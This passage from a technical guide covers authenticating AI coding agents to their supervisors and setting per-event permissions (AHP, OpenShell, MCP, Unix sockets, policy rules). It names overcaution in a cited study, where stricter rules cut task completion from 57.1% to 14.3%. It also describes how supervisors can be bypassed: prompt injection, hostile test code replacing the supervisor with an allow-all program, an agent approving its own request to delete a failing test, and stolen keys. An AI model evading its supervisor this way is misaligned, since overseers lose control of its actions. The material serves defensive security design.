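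A mismatch between the certificate's name and the `agent_id` should raise an alarm, even though it may only mean that someone copied a configuration file from one agent to another. Without the comparison, nothing visibly fails, and the log shows what looks like a routine push request from `coder-3`. Recording the certificate's name beside the `agent_id` would at least let an investigator find the mismatch later.

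### OpenShell's shared certificate

OpenShell had a version of this problem in 2026. Its supervisors call a gateway to fetch policies and credentials, so the gateway has to know which sandbox each supervisor belongs to. On Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, the installer generated one client certificate and key that all the sandbox supervisors shared, according to the May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *Access Control*.

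According to NVIDIA's *Gateway Authentication*, from the same month, the gateway treated a caller as "sandbox-class" if its request had a verified client certificate but no user token. Such callers could upload logs, report on their policy, synchronise settings and look up credentials.

The handshake verified that each caller held the private key. But all callers shared the same key, so the handshake proved that a caller belonged to the system without proving which sandbox it was. The supervisor still ran inside the sandbox at that time, so an attacker who took full control of one sandbox would have had the shared key, and the certificate would not have stopped them from requesting another sandbox's credentials. The gateway's log would have shown a valid caller making a normal request.

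Pull request 1404, a change to OpenShell's code, gave each sandbox an identity of its own. The current version of NVIDIA's *Access Control* describes how a supervisor on Kubernetes now gets its credential:

1. The supervisor presents a token that Kubernetes issued for its pod, the group of containers in which it runs.
2. OpenShell's compute driver validates this token and gives the gateway the sandbox's ID and the identity of the running pod.
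3. The gateway compares the namespace (a division of the Kubernetes cluster), the permanent ID of the sandbox and the ID of the pod with its records from when the sandbox was created.
4. If everything matches, the gateway signs a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short piece of signed text, for that one sandbox. The supervisor attaches it to its later calls.

The pull request also made the gateway compare the sandbox ID in each sandbox-specific request with the ID in the token, the equivalent of checking `agent_id`. A log upload is a long stream of messages, so the gateway takes the ID from the first valid message and rejects any later message with a different one. The gateway won't issue or renew a token unless it has a stored record of the sandbox.

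On Kubernetes, supervisors no longer receive the client certificate or its key. They get only the CA's certificate, which they use to authenticate the gateway. NVIDIA thus fixed its faulty use of mutual TLS by removing it from this connection. Giving each sandbox its own certificate would also have solved the identity problem. The token has the advantage of passing through a proxy unchanged, but anyone who copies it can use it. In the example in NVIDIA's *Gateway Configuration File*, it lasts 3,600 seconds, so a stolen token would work for about as long as a stolen one-hour certificate and its key.

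The same example file still gives client certificates and keys to sandboxes that run under Docker, Podman or a small virtual machine. Gateways for these local set-ups can also identify human users by certificate. Anyone who enables this option should check that the gateway doesn't accept a sandbox's certificate as a user's.

OpenShell can also use SPIFFE when a supervisor needs a token for an outside service. The gateway then requires only that the supervisor's SPIFFE identity is valid and belongs to the gateway's own trust domain. This again proves only membership, so the gateway still needs the sandbox's JWT to identify which sandbox is calling.

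### Tying a token to its owner

OpenShell's JWT is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it from a log or a process's memory can use it until it expires. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen copy works. Anthropic's *Token reference* describes tokens that each name one agent in one organisation. Claude reuses each token for about five minutes, half its lifetime. Because one token normally covers many requests, Anthropic warns recipients not to treat a repeated token ID as a replay, so they can't detect a stolen copy by watching for repeats.

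Another approach also requires the caller to prove that it holds a key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, does this for OAuth 2.0, a widely used system in which an authorisation server issues tokens for other services. The authorisation server puts a hash of the client's certificate into the token. When the client uses the token over mutual TLS, the recipient compares that hash with the certificate on the connection. Someone who has stolen only the token fails this check. However, the token is tied to one certificate, so an agent that renews its certificate every 30 minutes needs a new token each time.

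With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449), the client creates a key pair instead of using a certificate, and the authorisation server records the public key's hash in the token. With each request, the client sends a fresh signature over the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the token. The proof is part of the request, so it works even if a proxy terminates the TLS connection. But the signature doesn't cover the request body, where an AHP event would be, so a malicious proxy could change `cargo test` to another command and the proof would remain valid.

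#### Grimlock

*Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design from the games company Roblox for communication between agents on different machines, ties a token to a single TLS connection. Each agent runs in its own confidential VM, and each host has a guard, a proxy in another confidential VM. The agent opens an ordinary network connection, and eBPF programs, which run in the Linux kernel, redirect the traffic to the guard, so the agent's code needs no changes.

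The two guards set up a normal TLS 1.3 connection. Before they release any of the agents' data, they both compute a value from it:

```text
cb = Exporter(TLS, label, ctx)
```

The exporter is a standard TLS function that derives a new value from a connection's secret keys. Here `ctx` contains a fresh random number, the intended recipient and the permissions the sending agent requests. Both ends of the connection get the same `cb`, but any other connection gives a different one.

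The receiving guard then returns hardware-signed evidence that identifies the software it is running and includes a hash of `cb`. A verifier checks the evidence against the operator's policy and issues a short-lived "scope token" that lists the permissions and is valid only for this connection. The receiving guard checks the token's permissions, recipient, expiry time and connection before it passes any data to the destination agent. An attacker gains nothing by copying the token to another connection or relaying the hardware evidence from an honest machine.

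Grimlock offers the tightest binding of these methods, but Wu and colleagues report no measurements of its speed or security. They assume that the agent's software may be malicious and try to avoid the guard, but they don't discuss what happens if an agent takes over the kernel that runs the redirection programs. The TLS connection ends at the guards, so the link between a connection and a particular agent depends on each guard's records.

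| Credential | What the caller needs besides the token | Does it work through a proxy that ends TLS? |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Nothing | Yes |
| Certificate-bound token (RFC 8705) | The certificate's private key | Only if the proxy reliably passes the certificate on |
| DPoP token (RFC 9449) | A private key, to sign each request | Yes |
| Grimlock scope token | Control of one end of the same TLS connection | No, the guards must be the two ends |

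Mutual TLS with one certificate per agent is enough for the coding agent, and a separate token would add little. If a proxy has to terminate the TLS connection, DPoP is better than a plain bearer token, provided the operator trusts the proxy with the events.

### MCP's rules for HTTP

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. It doesn't govern supervisors, but a supervisor that accepts events over HTTP has much the same authentication problem, and MCP's rules are far more detailed than AHP's. The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, replaced the one from November 2025.

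Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Implementations that support it over HTTP "should" follow its rules, while those that use stdio take their credentials from the environment instead. The main rules for HTTP are these:

- The client sends a bearer token with every request, in the `Authorization` header. It must not put the token in the URL query, which is where AHP 2.4 puts a WebSocket credential.
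- When the client requests a token, it must name the server that will receive it. The server must reject tokens meant for anyone else.
- The server must not pass the client's token on to another service. If it did, that service couldn't distinguish the client from the server acting in the client's name.
- The server answers 401 to an invalid or expired token. If a valid token lacks the necessary permission, the answer is 403.

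The July revision also tightened how clients obtain tokens. If a reply names the authorisation server, Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to check that name before they exchange a login code for a token. Clients must also keep separate credentials for each authorisation server. These rules stop a client from sending one server's code or credentials to another.

The revision also removed sessions and the opening handshake. Each request now includes the client's self-reported name and version, which, like `agent_id`, don't prove its identity. The server has to rely on the token, and developers can't mistake a session ID for proof of identity because the protocol no longer has one.

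MCP's list of supported standards includes neither RFC 8705 nor DPoP, so its tokens are plain bearer tokens, and the audience rule is the main limit on what a thief can do with one. Agents also need to know which server provides a tool. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents connected to several MCP servers can run a tool from the wrong provider, and attributes this to the lack of a mandatory check that ties each tool to its provider's identity.

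### Common failures

#### A proxy drops the identity

Many organisations put a proxy in front of their servers to handle TLS. The proxy verifies the agent's certificate and then opens a second connection to the supervisor, which never receives that certificate. If the proxy doesn't pass on the agent's name, the supervisor can't tell callers apart.

In NVIDIA's documented setup for such proxies, the OpenShell gateway accepts user calls without credentials and treats them as coming from an unauthenticated local developer. The gateway still requires JWTs from sandbox supervisors, so they keep their separate identities. NVIDIA warns against exposing a gateway in this mode to a public network.

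The proxy usually solves this by writing the verified name into an HTTP header. It must first delete any copy of that header the caller sent. The supervisor must also accept connections only from the proxy, because a caller that connected directly could forge the header. An operator can detect a dropped identity when the log attributes every event to the same caller, usually the proxy.

AHP's HTTP code in releases 2.0.2 and 2.3.1 doesn't handle client certificates, so the coding agent needs a proxy at each end of the connection, one to present its certificate and one to verify it. The verifying proxy must either compare the name in the certificate with the `agent_id` or pass the name to another component that does.

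#### The client check is off

The May 2026 version of OpenShell had a setting, `disableGatewayAuth`, that kept TLS on but stopped requiring client certificates. In the current version, leaving the client CA value empty turns off the client certificate check. Either setting can be legitimate, such as when users log in with tokens, but someone might also use it to get past a certificate error and forget to change it back.

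When a supervisor does not require client certificates, agents that have them still connect, the traffic is still encrypted, and monitoring shows no errors. An operator can test for this fault by connecting without a certificate and trying to read a reply. If one arrives, the supervisor is accepting unauthenticated clients.

#### The agent can read its own key

If hostile code copies the agent's private key and uses it elsewhere, the supervisor may receive connections from two addresses with the same certificate, or events in the agent's name after the agent has shut down. It may receive nothing unusual if the hostile code stays on the agent's machine.

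NVIDIA addressed this in NemoClaw, a package built on OpenShell. Version 0.0.85 rejects supervisor TLS credentials that reach child processes. Anthropic similarly protects its identity tokens by handling them in a separate proxy, never in Claude's sandbox. A small program running under a different user account could hold the coding agent's key and connect to the supervisor. A hardware chip that never releases the key would also prevent copying.

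These measures prevent theft but not misuse. Hostile code that can send messages through the helper program can still impersonate the agent while it runs. The helper should therefore accept connections only from the agent's main process, which is possible only if the tests run in their own sandbox.

### What attestation adds

A certificate identifies whoever holds a key but carries no information about how they behave. It stays valid if prompt injection misleads the agent, or if someone replaces the agent's software and leaves the key in place.

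Attestation, which Airlock uses to pair its VMs, can detect the replaced software. A CA can require an attestation report before it issues a certificate. The certificate then shows the supervisor which agent is calling and that the agent's machine started with approved software. If certificates last one hour, the CA could require a new report every 30 minutes.

As with Airlock, though, such a report normally describes the software only as it was at startup. It doesn't cover a language model on another company's server or the text that the agent reads while it works, so prompt injection won't change the hashes in the next report.

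## Securing stdio pipes and local sockets

Mutual TLS protects the coding agent's connection to its remote supervisor, but the agent first has to pass its events to the local helper program that holds its private key. In smaller set-ups, the supervisor also runs locally. Programs on the same machine can communicate through a pipe or a Unix socket, and the operating system, rather than a certificate, determines who can use the channel.

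### How stdio works

Every program starts with three open streams: standard input, standard output and standard error, which is for logs and warnings. When one program starts another, it can connect these streams to pipes, which carry bytes in one direction. In AHP's default arrangement, the agent starts the supervisor, writes events to its standard input and reads decisions from its standard output. Each message, such as the `pre_action` event for `cargo test`, is a single line of JSON. MCP uses the same format for local tool servers, and according to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the format works unchanged over a Unix socket.

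A stdio pipe has no address, so nobody can reach it over the network, and a process normally gets one end only by inheriting it from the process that started it. The operating system also stops programs running under other user accounts from opening the pipe, unless they have administrator rights.

Programs running under the same account as the supervisor face far fewer restrictions. They can stop or kill the supervisor and edit any file the account owns. Depending on the system's settings, they may also be able to read the supervisor's memory or open its pipes. The AHP 2.0 document on Docs.rs lists "Process isolation" as an advantage of stdio. This isolation stops a crash in one process from corrupting the other's memory, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who shares the account.

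Hostile code in the project's tests is such an attacker. If it edited `harness.py`, the local supervisor's program file, the change would take effect the next time the supervisor started. An operator could detect this by comparing the file's hash with one stored elsewhere, or by looking for restarts that nobody ordered.

### Who starts the supervisor

An agent that starts its own supervisor chooses the supervisor's program, arguments, environment and account. AHP's stdio client (release 2.3.1, on Docs.rs) changes neither the account nor the environment, so the supervisor inherits both from the agent. The supervisor also inherits the agent's standard error stream, so its log goes to the same place as the agent's errors.

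Anyone who can change the agent's settings can replace the supervisor with a program that approves every action. The handshake would still succeed and the decisions would be well formed. If the agent can write to its own configuration file, a prompt injection could cause this without any hostile code.

This arrangement also causes trouble when either program crashes. If the agent exits, the supervisor's standard input closes and the supervisor normally exits too, so it can't report the agent's exit. If the supervisor crashes, the agent has to restart it. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients restart a crashed server, which works well because that protocol is stateless. An AHP supervisor, however, may keep state. If it counts the agent's downloads in memory, every restart clears the count and lets the agent exceed its hourly limit. The supervisor should keep the count in a file that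 the agent can't write to, but this isn't possible when both programs run under the same account.

The supervisor can start the agent instead. It then sets the agent's account and environment, detects when the agent exits, and can kill it. The supervisor has to start the agent under a second account, because a child process can kill a parent running under the same account. This usually requires administrator rights. The stdio client in AHP 2.3.1 doesn't support this arrangement, because it can only start a program and has no function for using pipes that the agent inherited.

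A third option is to have the operating system's service manager start the supervisor under a separate account from the agent's. The supervisor keeps running if the agent crashes, and hostile code under the agent's account can't kill it or edit its files. Neither program starts the other, so they can't inherit a pipe. They need a named channel instead, and the supervisor needs a way to check who is connecting.

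| Arrangement | Who chooses the supervisor's program? | Can hostile code under the agent's account tamper with the supervisor? | Channel in AHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts supervisor | The agent | Yes | stdio |
| Supervisor starts agent, same account | The operator | Yes | Unix socket |
| Supervisor starts agent under a second account | The operator | Not without a further flaw | Unix socket |
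| Separate service under its own account | The operator | Not without a further flaw | Unix socket |

### Encrypting the pipe

As another defence for local channels, AHP 2.0 proposes optional encryption of stdio with libsodium, a widely used cryptography library, though the package never seems to have included it. The document on Docs.rs doesn't specify where the keys are stored, how the two ends exchange them, or what an encrypted message looks like.

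The first problem is where to keep the key. If it is in a file that both programs can read, anything else running under their shared account can read it too. An environment variable has the same weakness and also passes to every program that the agent starts, unless the agent removes it. It is better for the two programs to agree on a fresh key at each start and keep it only in memory, but this fails if other programs under the account can read that memory or if someone has already replaced `harness.py`.

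Encryption would also do little against the four adversaries. An outsider on the network can't reach the pipe. Another team's agent can't open the pipe from a different account, and can usually get the key if it runs under the same account. A misled agent is a legitimate end of the pipe, so its events arrive correctly encrypted. Hostile code in the tests runs under the agent's account and has the same access to keys and program files as the agent.

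Some Linux systems stop programs under one account from reading each other's memory but still let them open each other's pipes. On those systems, encryption with keys held only in memory would keep the messages private. Hostile code could still kill the supervisor or edit its program file, so separate accounts are the better fix.

Encryption is more useful if a pipe passes through a process that neither end trusts. Suppose the agent runs in a container and a third-party tool relays messages between it and a supervisor outside. That tool can read every event and could change a `block` to an `allow`. If the agent and the supervisor have keys that the tool can't read, they can prevent both by encrypting and authenticating each message.

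The design needs a counter in each message, or the tool could repeat an old `allow`. It also has to encode the encrypted bytes as text, because they may contain a newline. The usual encoding, base64, makes messages about a third longer. The tool can still delay or drop messages, so the agent must refuse to act without a decision. Mutual TLS through the pipe would solve all of these problems except delayed or dropped messages. It is a well-tested protocol and a better choice than inventing a format around libsodium.

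### A Unix socket between separate accounts

A Unix socket is a channel between programs on one machine that has a path in the file system, such as `/run/ahp/agent.sock`. The operating system can restrict who connects to it and can let each program check which user account the other runs under. The Agent Harness Protocol (AHP) gained support for Unix sockets only recently. In *a3s-ahp 2.3.0*, the source file for this transport contains only a to-do note, while release 2.3.1 has a working client.

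For the coding agent, the socket connects the agent to the helper, which forwards events to the remote supervisor over mutual TLS. A local supervisor could take the helper's place with the same settings. The set-up has six steps:

1. Create three accounts without administrator rights: `coder-3` for the agent, `coder-3-tests` for the commands it runs, and `ahp-relay` for the helper.
2. Create a directory for the socket that only the helper can write to. If the agent could write there, it could delete the socket and put another in its place.
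3. Create a group, `ahp-clients`, that may connect to the socket, and make `coder-3` its only ordinary member.
4. For each new connection, have the helper ask the operating system for the caller's user ID and close the connection if it isn't that of `coder-3`.
5. Have the helper compare the `agent_id` in every event with the account that connected.
6. Give the agent the socket's path instead of a program to start.

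On a Linux machine that uses the systemd service manager, this service file covers the directory and socket permissions:

```ini
# /etc/systemd/system/ahp-relay.service
[Service]
User=ahp-relay
Group=ahp-clients
RuntimeDirectory=ahp
RuntimeDirectoryMode=0750
UMask=0117
ExecStart=/usr/local/bin/ahp-relay
Restart=on-failure
```

Here `/usr/local/bin/ahp-relay` is a program that the operator has to supply, since the Unix socket file in 2.3.1 on Docs.rs contains only the connecting side. When it starts and creates its socket, the permissions should be:

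```text
drwxr-x---  ahp-relay  ahp-clients  /run/ahp
srw-rw----  ahp-relay  ahp-clients  /run/ahp/agent.sock
```

To connect to a socket on Linux, a program needs write permission on the socket and permission to pass through its directory. Some older Unix systems ignore the socket's permissions, so only the directory's permissions restrict access there.

The user ID check takes only a few lines. In Python on Linux, it would be:

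```python
import pwd, socket, struct

AGENT_UID = pwd.getpwnam("coder-3").pw_uid

def accept_agent(listener):
    conn, _ = listener.accept()
    raw = conn.getsockopt(socket.SOL_SOCKET, socket.SO_PEERCRED,
                          struct.calcsize("iII"))
    pid, uid, gid = struct.unpack("iII", raw)
    if uid != AGENT_UID:
        conn.close()
        return None
    return conn
```

The kernel supplies the user ID, so the caller can't forge it the way it could forge an `agent_id`. The process ID that comes with it is less reliable because the system can reuse the number after a process exits.

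A3S's configuration for A3S Code takes the path in a transport object:

```js
const session = agent.session('/workspace', {
  ahpTransport: new UnixSocketTransport('/run/ahp/agent.sock'),
});
```

In 2.3.1, AHP's client doesn't check the helper's user ID in return. That is acceptable here because only `ahp-relay` and the administrator can create a socket in `/run/ahp`. In a directory that everyone can write to, such as `/tmp`, another program could create the socket first and receive the agent's events.

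An operator can test the set-up by trying to connect from `coder-3-tests`. The attempt should fail with "permission denied". If someone has added that account to `ahp-clients` by mistake, the connection opens, but the helper closes it immediately. The helper should log each of these refusals.

#### What the user ID doesn't prove

The user ID identifies the account but not the program, so any shell command the agent runs under `coder-3` can connect to the helper and send its own events. The agent therefore has to run all its tools under `coder-3-tests`. An ordinary account can't start programs as another user, so a small launcher with that specific right has to start the tools.

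The check also applies only when the connection opens. If a test inherited the agent's open connection, the helper would still identify it as `coder-3`. According to Rust's *UnixStream*, Rust avoids this where the platform allows by marking each new socket so that the system closes it when the process runs another program. In other languages, developers need to check the default.

Two containers may use the same user ID, so the helper can't tell them apart unless the operator gives each container its own range of IDs. A separate socket for each container, visible only inside it, solves this.

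A3S doesn't offer Unix sockets on Windows, so an agent there has to use stdio or a network transport. Any account on the machine can connect to an HTTP server on the loopback address, so the server must require a credential even though the traffic stays local.

### Credentials in the environment

For stdio, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no equivalent of the user ID check. Under the protocol, stdio implementations should take their credentials from the environment, a set of named values that a process receives when it starts. Such a credential is usually meant to let the server call another service, such as a code repository. It doesn't prove to the server which program started it.

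The secret is therefore available to all the code in the server's process, including every library. *Local MCP Security* (hi120ki, 2025) warns that malicious code in an open-source library could read the environment and steal an access token that never expires. Any program the process starts also inherits the secret, unless the process removes it first. An operator would see nothing unusual on the machine and might notice the theft only when someone used the token from an unfamiliar address.

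The same problem arises in reverse with AHP's stdio client. If the coding agent has a repository token in its environment, the supervisor it starts also receives the token, which it does not need. ExMCP, an MCP library for Elixir, is safer by default because it passes on only a short list of variables plus any the developer names. oxi-agent, a Rust package, refuses to let a server's configuration override four variables that control which libraries a program loads. AHP's client has neither protection, so operators who use stdio should start the supervisor through a wrapper that clears the environment.

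### Launching local MCP servers

A client starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration, so anyone who can write that configuration can run programs under the user's account. Security researchers found several problems of this kind in 2025 and 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) reports data leaks and multiple critical CVEs (publicly catalogued software flaws) in MCP and agent deployments.

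One of them, CVE-2025-49596, was in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* describes the tool's two parts as a page in the developer's browser and a local proxy that can start processes and connect to any MCP server. The boundary between the browser and the proxy failed, so a website could run commands on the developer's machine. The proxy was designed to start programs, so the commands didn't have to break out of a sandbox.

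MCP's maintainers address these risks with guidance for developers and have not changed the transport, so the client still launches the server in the July 2026 revision. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the client's privileges. It says that a client offering one-click installation must show the user the exact command in full, mark it as potentially dangerous and get explicit approval. The client should also run the server in a sandbox with few rights. For server developers, the guidance recommends using stdio so that only the client has access, or protecting a local HTTP server with a token or a restricted socket.

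The sandbox is more dependable than user consent. Many people will approve a command they don't understand, and a harmless-looking command can start a server that contains harmful code. A supervisor may also have to start when nobody is present to give consent. The command that starts the coding agent's supervisor or helper should be in a file that only an administrator can change, as in the systemd example.

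### Framing errors

Only newlines separate messages on a pipe or a Unix socket, so a small mistake can merge, lose or misdirect a decision. In AHP, most of these mistakes look the same to an operator because the agent reports a timeout. The client then returns an error, which the agent must treat as a refusal.

#### Stray output

The supervisor's standard output should carry only protocol messages. A forgotten `print` in its policy code adds stray text. AHP's client in version 2.3.1 silently ignores any line it can't parse, so a stray line often does no harm. But if the stray text doesn't end with a newline, it joins the next decision on the same line and the client discards both.

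It is more dangerous for a supervisor to print part of an event, because that text comes from the agent's side and the client may accept it as a decision if it has the form of a reply. The supervisor can guard against this by redirecting ordinary output to standard error as soon as it starts and reserving the original stream for replies.

Two threads that write at once can also mix their messages. To prevent this, mermaid-cli, a Rust package with an MCP client, holds a lock while it writes each message, and AHP's stdio client does the same.

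Standard error can cause a different fault, because the example in the AHP 2.0 document connects it to a pipe that the agent never reads. A pipe usually holds 64 KiB, according to Model Context Protocol's *StdioTransport extends BaseTransport*, the documentation for a PHP client. If the supervisor logs 100 bytes to standard error for each event, the pipe fills after about 655 events (65,536 ÷ 100). The supervisor then stops at its next log entry and makes no more decisions. A short test can easily miss this fault. The 2.3.1 client avoids it by not creating that pipe.

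#### Oversized lines

AHP's client in 2.3.1 and its server in 2.0.2 read until a newline, with no limit on line length. A very long line, such as a `post_action` report with a large program output, can therefore use up the receiver's memory. Other projects limit line length, for example to 4 MiB in the PHP client and 10 MB in oxi-agent.

A receiver that rejects a long line must discard everything up to the next newline, or it will treat the remainder as a new message. It may also be unable to send a refusal, because it hasn't parsed the line and doesn't have the request's `id`. The agent should therefore check the length before it sends a blocking event and, if the event is too long, refuse the action without sending the event.

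A line that isn't valid UTF-8 ends the 2.3.1 client's reading loop, and every later request times out until the agent reconnects. Such a line also ends the 2.0.2 server's stdio loop.

#### Mismatched identifiers

The `id` links a decision to its request. The 2.3.1 client keeps a list of waiting requests and discards any reply whose `id` isn't on it. It removes a request from the list after a timeout, so an `allow` that arrives late has no effect. The 2.4 client on Docs.rs also checks that the reply's `id` matches the request.

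The message definitions on Docs.rs show that AHP's Rust code also requires every `id` to be text, although JSON-RPC permits numbers too. If an agent sends the number 7, the 2.0.2 server can't read the message as a request and probably handles it as a notification, which gets no decision. The example Python supervisor on Docs.rs accepts numbers but treats a request whose `id` is 0 or an empty string as a notification. With that supervisor, an agent that numbers its requests from zero would time out on the first one and work normally afterwards.

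An `id` is unique only within one connection, so two agents that share a helper may both send a request called `req-7`. If the helper forwards both over a single connection to the supervisor, one agent could receive the other's `allow`. The helper should open a separate connection for each agent, which their separate certificates require anyway.

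## Permissions for each type of event

After a certificate or user ID identifies `coder-3` as the source of an event, the supervisor still has to decide what `coder-3` may do. For this, the AHP 2.0 document on Docs.rs offers "Fine-grained permissions per event type", which could mean message permissions or action permissions. A message permission determines whether a principal may send or read a kind of message, such as a `pre_action` event. An action permission determines whether the action described in the message may go ahead. The coding agent needs a message permission to ask about any push, but should still get a `block` if it asks to push to the wrong branch.

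If a supervisor checks only message permissions, any agent allowed to send requests can take any action it requests. If it checks only action permissions, it may judge every push correctly but still let an agent read another team's stored facts or approve its own escalated action.

### AHP's permission object

The 2.0 document gives a single example:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "pre_action": ["read", "write"],
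    "post_action": ["read"],
    "query": ["read"]
  }
}
```

The object doesn't specify a principal, and the document doesn't define "read" or "write". If the object applies to an agent and "write" means sending, the agent may send a `pre_action` but not a `post_action` or a `query`, so it could ask for permission but never report a result. If the words describe the action instead, "read" might cover listing a directory and "write" might cover changing a file. That makes sense for `pre_action`, but a `post_action` reports something that has already happened, so there is nothing left to permit.

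The object probably belongs to the supervisor, or to a program attached to it, which is allowed to see all three kinds of event and change the action in a `pre_action`. If so, the object places no limit on the agent. It also omits `pre_prompt`, and the document doesn't specify whether everyone or no one can access a missing type. Two developers could implement this in opposite ways and both claim to follow the document, so an operator is better off writing separate rules for messages and actions.

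### Who may send and read each message

Message permissions fit in a table because there are few principals and few message types. In the running example, the principals are the two agents, a reviewer who rules on escalated actions, an auditor who reads the log, and an administrator who maintains the policy.

| Message or operation | Coding agent | Documentation agent | Reviewer | Auditor | Administrator |
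|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `handshake`, session start and end, `heartbeat`, `error` | Send | Send | No | Read | No |
| `pre_action`, `pre_prompt` | Send, and read the decision | Send, and read the decision | Read if escalated | Read | No |
| `post_action`, `post_response` | Send | Send | No | Read | No |
| `query` | Send, and read the answer | No | No | Read | No |
| `memory_recall`, `context_perception` | No | Send, and read the reply | No | Read | No |
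| Ruling on an escalated action | No | No | Send | Read | No |
| `ahp/control` | No | No | No | Read | Send |
| Change to the policy | No | No | No | Read | Send |

Each agent may send events only in its own name. Permission to send `memory_recall` or `context_perception` also lets an agent read the stored facts and file snippets in the replies, which the coding agent's job doesn't require. The coding agent also must not be able to approve or reject escalated actions, because if it were misled it could approve its own request to delete the failing test. The 2.0 document lists `ahp/control` as a method without explaining what it does, so agents should not be allowed to use it.

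The supervisor should refuse any combination that isn't in the table. A new event type then won't work until someone adds it, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. If the supervisor allowed unlisted combinations, every agent would gain the new type without anyone noticing.

If the sender is not permitted to use a blocking event type, the supervisor should reject the event with a JSON-RPC error instead of returning `block`. The log will then distinguish events rejected for lack of permission from permitted requests that the supervisor refused. The agent's software must treat both responses as a refusal. Notifications get no reply, so a rejected `post_action` will appear only in the supervisor's log.

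### OpenShell's roles

OpenShell's gateway checks the caller's role before it runs each remote call, such as `CreateSandbox`. The fullest list of these permissions is in *feat(auth): add OIDC/Keycloak authentication with RBAC and scope-based permissions* (mrunalp, 2026), a proposed change to OpenShell's code that was still open in April 2026. In this list, a "provider" is a stored credential for an outside service.

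| Caller | Permitted calls |
|---|---|
| Anyone, without logging in | Health checks and a list of the available calls |
| Sandbox supervisor | Reports on its policy, log uploads and a few others |
| User | Create, list and delete sandboxes, and run commands in them; list and read providers |
| Administrator | Create, change and delete providers; change settings and policies; approve draft policies |

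A user's token can also carry scopes, such as `sandbox:read` or `provider:write`. When the operator turns scopes on, the caller needs both the right role and the right scope. An administrator can then give an automated job a token that only allows it to list sandboxes, even if the account's role permits more. In mrunalp's test instructions, a token with only the two sandbox scopes can be used to list sandboxes but not providers, and the error names the missing scope.

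A call that isn't in the scope list requires `openshell:all`, the scope for everything, so forgetting to list a call blocks it for tokens with narrower scopes. The first version of the change omitted `GetInferenceBundle` from the calls open to sandboxes, and sandboxes couldn't refresh their routes to language models until a later commit added it. The same change also had to make the gateway check the arguments of `UpdateConfig` as well as its name, because a sandbox may call it only to synchronise its policy.

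NVIDIA's documentation describes the same two user roles and calls the system "method-level authorization". Individual users don't own sandbox and provider records. A user allowed to delete sandboxes can presumably delete a colleague's, because the role check covers the call and not the particular sandbox. NVIDIA recommends separate gateways, or some other external separation, for users who must not see or attach each other's sandboxes and providers. Similarly, OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* describes the roles in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, as a guardrail within one trusted domain and recommends separate gateways for strong separation.

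OpenShell can also run without roles. If the operator leaves both role names empty, the gateway accepts any valid token from the configured login service and shows no error. Everyone who can log in then has administrator rights, unless scopes restrict them. An operator can test for this by logging in as an ordinary user and trying to create a provider.

### A policy for the coding agent

For action permissions, the policy is a function:

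```text
decision = policy(principal, action, resource, context)
```

The principal is the name authenticated by the connection. The action is an operation such as a push, and the resource is what it affects, such as a branch. The context is anything else that matters to the decision, such as whether the network is enabled. If the policy is a fixed set of rules, the same inputs always give the same decision, so an operator can rerun an old event to find out why the supervisor allowed it. A language model acting as the judge doesn't guarantee the same decision on a rerun.

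In a simplified notation, the coding agent's policy might be:

```yaml
principal: coder-3
default: block
rules:
  - id: tests-offline
    action: run_tests
    when: directory == "/workspace" and network == "off"
    decision: allow
  - id: tests-online
    action: run_tests
    when: directory == "/workspace" and network == "on"
    decision: modify
    set: { network: "off" }
  - id: edit-files
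    action: edit_file
    when: path is inside "/workspace"
    decision: allow
  - id: change-tests
    action: [edit_file, delete_file]
    when: path is inside "/workspace/tests"
    decision: escalate
  - id: build-settings
    action: [edit_file, delete_file]
    when: path is inside "/workspace/.ci"
    decision: block
  - id: download
    action: download_package
    when: registry == "packages.example.org"
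    decision: allow
  - id: push-fix
    action: push
    when: repository == "project" and branch == "fix/failing-test"
          and force == false
    decision: allow
```

If several rules match, the strictest decision applies. An edit to a test file matches both `edit-files` and `change-tests`, so it goes to a person. The `build-settings` rule protects files that control what the company's build servers run after a push. An event that matches no rule gets a `block`, such as a push to the main branch or a call to a tool added to the agent later. The hourly download limit is not included because a rule about a single event can't count earlier ones.

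The sample supervisor in the AHP 2.0 document instead allows everything, including every `pre_prompt`, except a `pre_action` that a function called `is_dangerous` recognises. If the function's author didn't think of a dangerous action, that action goes ahead and the log shows an ordinary `allow`.

#### Missing facts and faulty rules

Rules also differ in what happens when the supervisor lacks a fact. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a system that turns a company's written policies into rules for an agent's tool calls. They point out that a prohibition silently allows an action if the fact it depends on is missing, whereas a precondition blocks the action until the fact is available. For example, a rule that blocks pushes to protected branches would allow a push if the supervisor didn't know whether the branch was protected. In the policy above, `push-fix` requires `force` to be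 false, so a push without that field matches no rule and gets a `block`.

Stricter rules can stop an agent from doing much of its useful work. In one test, on an agent that handled Slack messages, a prohibition checked an argument that the tool didn't have, so it never applied. After a broader rule replaced it, none of the 105 attacks ran, down from 15. But the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

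Yu and colleagues used a language model to draft rules. Their checks found structural defects that made 29 of 79 drafts for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer unworkable. One draft blocked every tool until the customer's identity was known, including the only tools that could establish it.

Some rules are well formed but cause problems that show up only in use. The researchers replay new rules over recordings of an agent running without rules, and count how often each one would have refused a call in a successful run. For a telecoms company, one rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The coding agent's operator could do the same with a week of recorded `pre_action` events before turning the policy on.

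### Why `bash` is too broad

The policy above is written for tools called `run_tests` and `push`, but AHP's sample events have a tool called `bash` and put the whole command in a text field. A rule that allows `bash` allows everything the account can do, including deleting the tests. The supervisor must either examine the command text or require narrower tools.

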